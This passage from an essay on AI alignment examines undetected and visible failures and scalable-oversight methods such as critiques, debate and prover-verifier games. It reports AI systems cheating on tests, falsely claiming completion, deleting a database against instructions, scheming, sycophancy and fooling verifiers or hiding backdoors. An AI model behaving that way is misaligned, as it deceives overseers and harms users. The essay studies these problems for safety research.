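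The example also supports the other side. A disappointing keyboard still types, and its hidden flaws don't grow into anything worse. One commenter on the post said that when he read about popular products, he mostly learned about clever features he had missed. He thought it was enough for a purchase to improve his life, even if an expert could think of a better product.

A bad measure can also become obvious before anyone acts on it. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimization problems in the 1940s, used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. One of Christiano's critics told this story to argue that people try a new method on everything, quickly see where it fails and stop using it there.

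But Dantzig only had to read the plan to reject it, so the vinegar is a visible artifact. He could also decline to drink it. Christiano was concerned about systems that act without waiting for anyone to read their recommendations, and about measures whose results look good.

Wentworth had anticipated a broader version of the objection, that large organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answered that twentieth-century organizations would have found it hard to wipe out humanity even by accident. A commenter thought competition was a bigger reason. In the commenter's view, a company that hides its failures loses customers, a government that does so loses elections or citizens, and the people involved move to healthier organizations long before the damage reaches everyone else.

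That protection depends on having many organizations that fail at different times and for different reasons. If they all use copies of the same model, they may share its flaws, and customers who leave one company will encounter the same errors at the next. The remaining protection will depend on how varied the models are and whether people can still work without them.

Science has a similar record of recovering from mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to explain why errors of judgement usually don't last in physics, where researchers can test their ideas. Psychology has corrected itself less reliably because its hypotheses are harder to test. They expect alignment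 research to correct itself even less reliably, since the most direct test would give a powerful system the opportunity to do serious harm.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A developer can learn whether a coding agent works by running its code, and nothing terrible happens if it doesn't. To learn whether an agent would misuse control of a power grid, developers can safely test it on a simulated grid, but they then have to judge whether it would behave the same way on a real one.

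Researchers catch many errors in today's models. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished. A tester who knows that a task is impossible can recognize any claim of success as false, but nobody has that advantage on an open research question.

So the objection holds for most undetected errors, probably including nearly all those in the RLHF experiments. Wentworth and Christiano are concerned with the few cases in which the event that exposes the error is also the disaster.

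### Visible failures that happen too fast

The second half of *What failure looks like* ends with a failure that everyone can see. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because scoring well is a way for them to gain it. At first they gain influence by being useful and seeming harmless. Later, during a war or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems stop behaving as intended, which disrupts others and starts a cascade. Christiano expected "lots of obvious destruction" and no chance to correct the mistake afterward.

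In this case people notice the failure at once, so *t*_d is early, but *t*_r is even earlier. The unworkable plans that Cannell considered harmless also fall under this case if their first steps do permanent damage.

AI agents have already acted before anyone inspected their actions. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. Nobody had reviewed the command before the agent ran it, but Lemkin noticed the loss and recovered the data.

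Someone who thinks hidden failures are worse could answer that a visible disaster usually has a hidden cause. In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems pass years of evaluation before they act against anyone. Wentworth similarly suggested leaded petrol as an analogy for slow, unnoticed harm that leaves people less able to prevent a more obvious catastrophe.

This explains some visible disasters but not all. A company under competitive pressure may deploy a system with a known fault, or give an agent wide access without asking anyone to review what it does. In neither case has anything fooled an evaluator. It would be safer to limit what the agent can do and require approval before irreversible steps. These measures help even if nobody gets better at judging outputs, but they work less well when the agent's requests for approval are misleading.

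Christiano also doubted that visible failures would give enough warning. If developers are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so have little idea how serious the next will be. Correcting visible failures is still worthwhile, but a long period without them is weak evidence of safety.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Undetected failures would matter much less if people could improve their evaluators as fast as models improve. They may be able to, because checking a solution often takes less work than finding it. Jason Wei gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Anyone can check a finished sudoku grid, and a visitor can quickly see that a website like Instagram works, even though it takes a team years to build.

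How well a visitor can judge the website depends on the question. He can tell that the pages load, but not that the site is secure. Wentworth gave the example of a contractor who delivers a large amount of code. The customer could try to prove that the code does what he wants, but stating exactly what he wants might take as much work as writing the program.

Other participants in the debate said that an evaluator doesn't need to check every possible output. If a programmer delivers code that is too hard to follow, the reviewer can send it back and ask for something simpler. Finding a security flaw in a large program is hard, but confirming one that someone else has pointed out is usually much easier. An evaluator with a good assistant may only have to confirm the flaws the assistant finds.

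This strategy works when the evaluator knows that they are unsure. One commenter on the delegation post divided hard-to-check outputs into those that leave a reviewer uncertain and those that leave them confident and wrong. The uncertain reviewer can reject the output, so only the confident one is in danger. The commenter thought good reviewers would rarely make confident mistakes, and that a system designed to tolerate errors could survive them. But training on approval can make confident mistakes more common among the errors that remain, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

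*Can we safely automate alignment research* is fairly optimistic about experiments, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, but less optimistic about conceptual work, where the main check is people thinking about the argument. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents make mistakes people wouldn't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.

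### Critiques, debate and checkable answers

Researchers have tried several ways to help evaluators find errors. The simplest is to have a second model write a critique that lists possible faults for the evaluator to check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people who read such critiques identified about 50% more flaws in summaries. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, but people had written those for the experiment, so training had not selected them for their ability to convince.

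*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to criticize computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those written by human reviewers 63% of the time. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which wastes evaluators' time and may teach them to ignore its critiques. The code came from models trained with RLHF, so some of the errors may have survived because they looked right, but the study didn't compare errors before and after that training.

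The auditor in the 2026 Old Bailey games is a closer test, because the prosecutors' reward directly encouraged invented evidence. But the auditor had the evidence list. A critic with no more information than the juror could have caught the inventions only if they were implausible.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues later used. The debaters could read the story, while the judges saw only the arguments and a marker showing which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Language-model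 judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without help.

They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the ones that a model of the judge rated most convincing, and the judges became more accurate. This directly tests errors optimized to convince, and the result is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found when people judged one model's argument alone. The honest debater also became more persuasive, and could quote from the text. But choosing among a few arguments is much weaker optimization than training a model for thousands of steps, and the questions had a definite answer in a text that both debaters could read.

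More recent results are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream beliefs, but by no more than 4.7 points among sceptics. The study assigned the models a side to argue but did not train them to mislead.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often an overseer succeeds when it is much weaker than the system it evaluates. The paper uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 10 points in 11 games. At a 400-point gap, the overseer would succeed in 51.7% of debates but only 10.0% of games that required it to detect a backdoor hidden in code. The stronger models were trying to win, so the errors were deliberate, though again nobody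 had trained the models on the overseers' mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt debate for a different reason. Debate is designed to break a large question into parts that a judge can check, but it has no good way to handle pieces of evidence that share an assumption. If five safety tests share an assumption, a judge could correctly approve each one and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

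The remaining method changes the answers instead of the evaluator. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. They rewarded a "helpful" solver for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" solver for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They then retrained the verifier on examples from both solvers and repeated the process.

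As training went on, people with limited time, who had taken no part in the training, became more accurate at checking the helpful solver's work but less accurate at checking the sneaky solver's. This is the clearest test of the three methods on errors optimized to convince. The verifier, by contrast, became harder to fool, so an evaluator who used it would have had some protection.

The same research gave developers a reason to want checkable answers even without a sneaky solver. Rewarding only correct final answers optimized for true quality but made solutions harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. Training for legibility helped, but it made the solver somewhat less accurate. The method also needed an answer key to train the verifier, so using it on open research questions would mean relying on what the models learned from school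 problems.

These methods affect how much retraining a scorer helps, which Cannell considered the natural remedy. If a critique or an opposing debater helps people reject a convincing error, the next reward model can learn from that rejection. Training will then push the solver toward errors that the assisted evaluator misses, so the assistance has to keep improving.

Companies catch some deceptive behaviour before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Apollo found high rates of scheming and deception and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic released a later one. OpenAI, by contrast, released its sycophantic GPT-4o update before recognizing the problem.

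One such success doesn't show how many failures the tests missed, but developers could estimate the number by having two teams search independently. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the second team found half of the first team's faults. It probably found about half of all the faults too, which gives a total of about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same faults, which is especially likely when the faults come from optimizing against human judgement.
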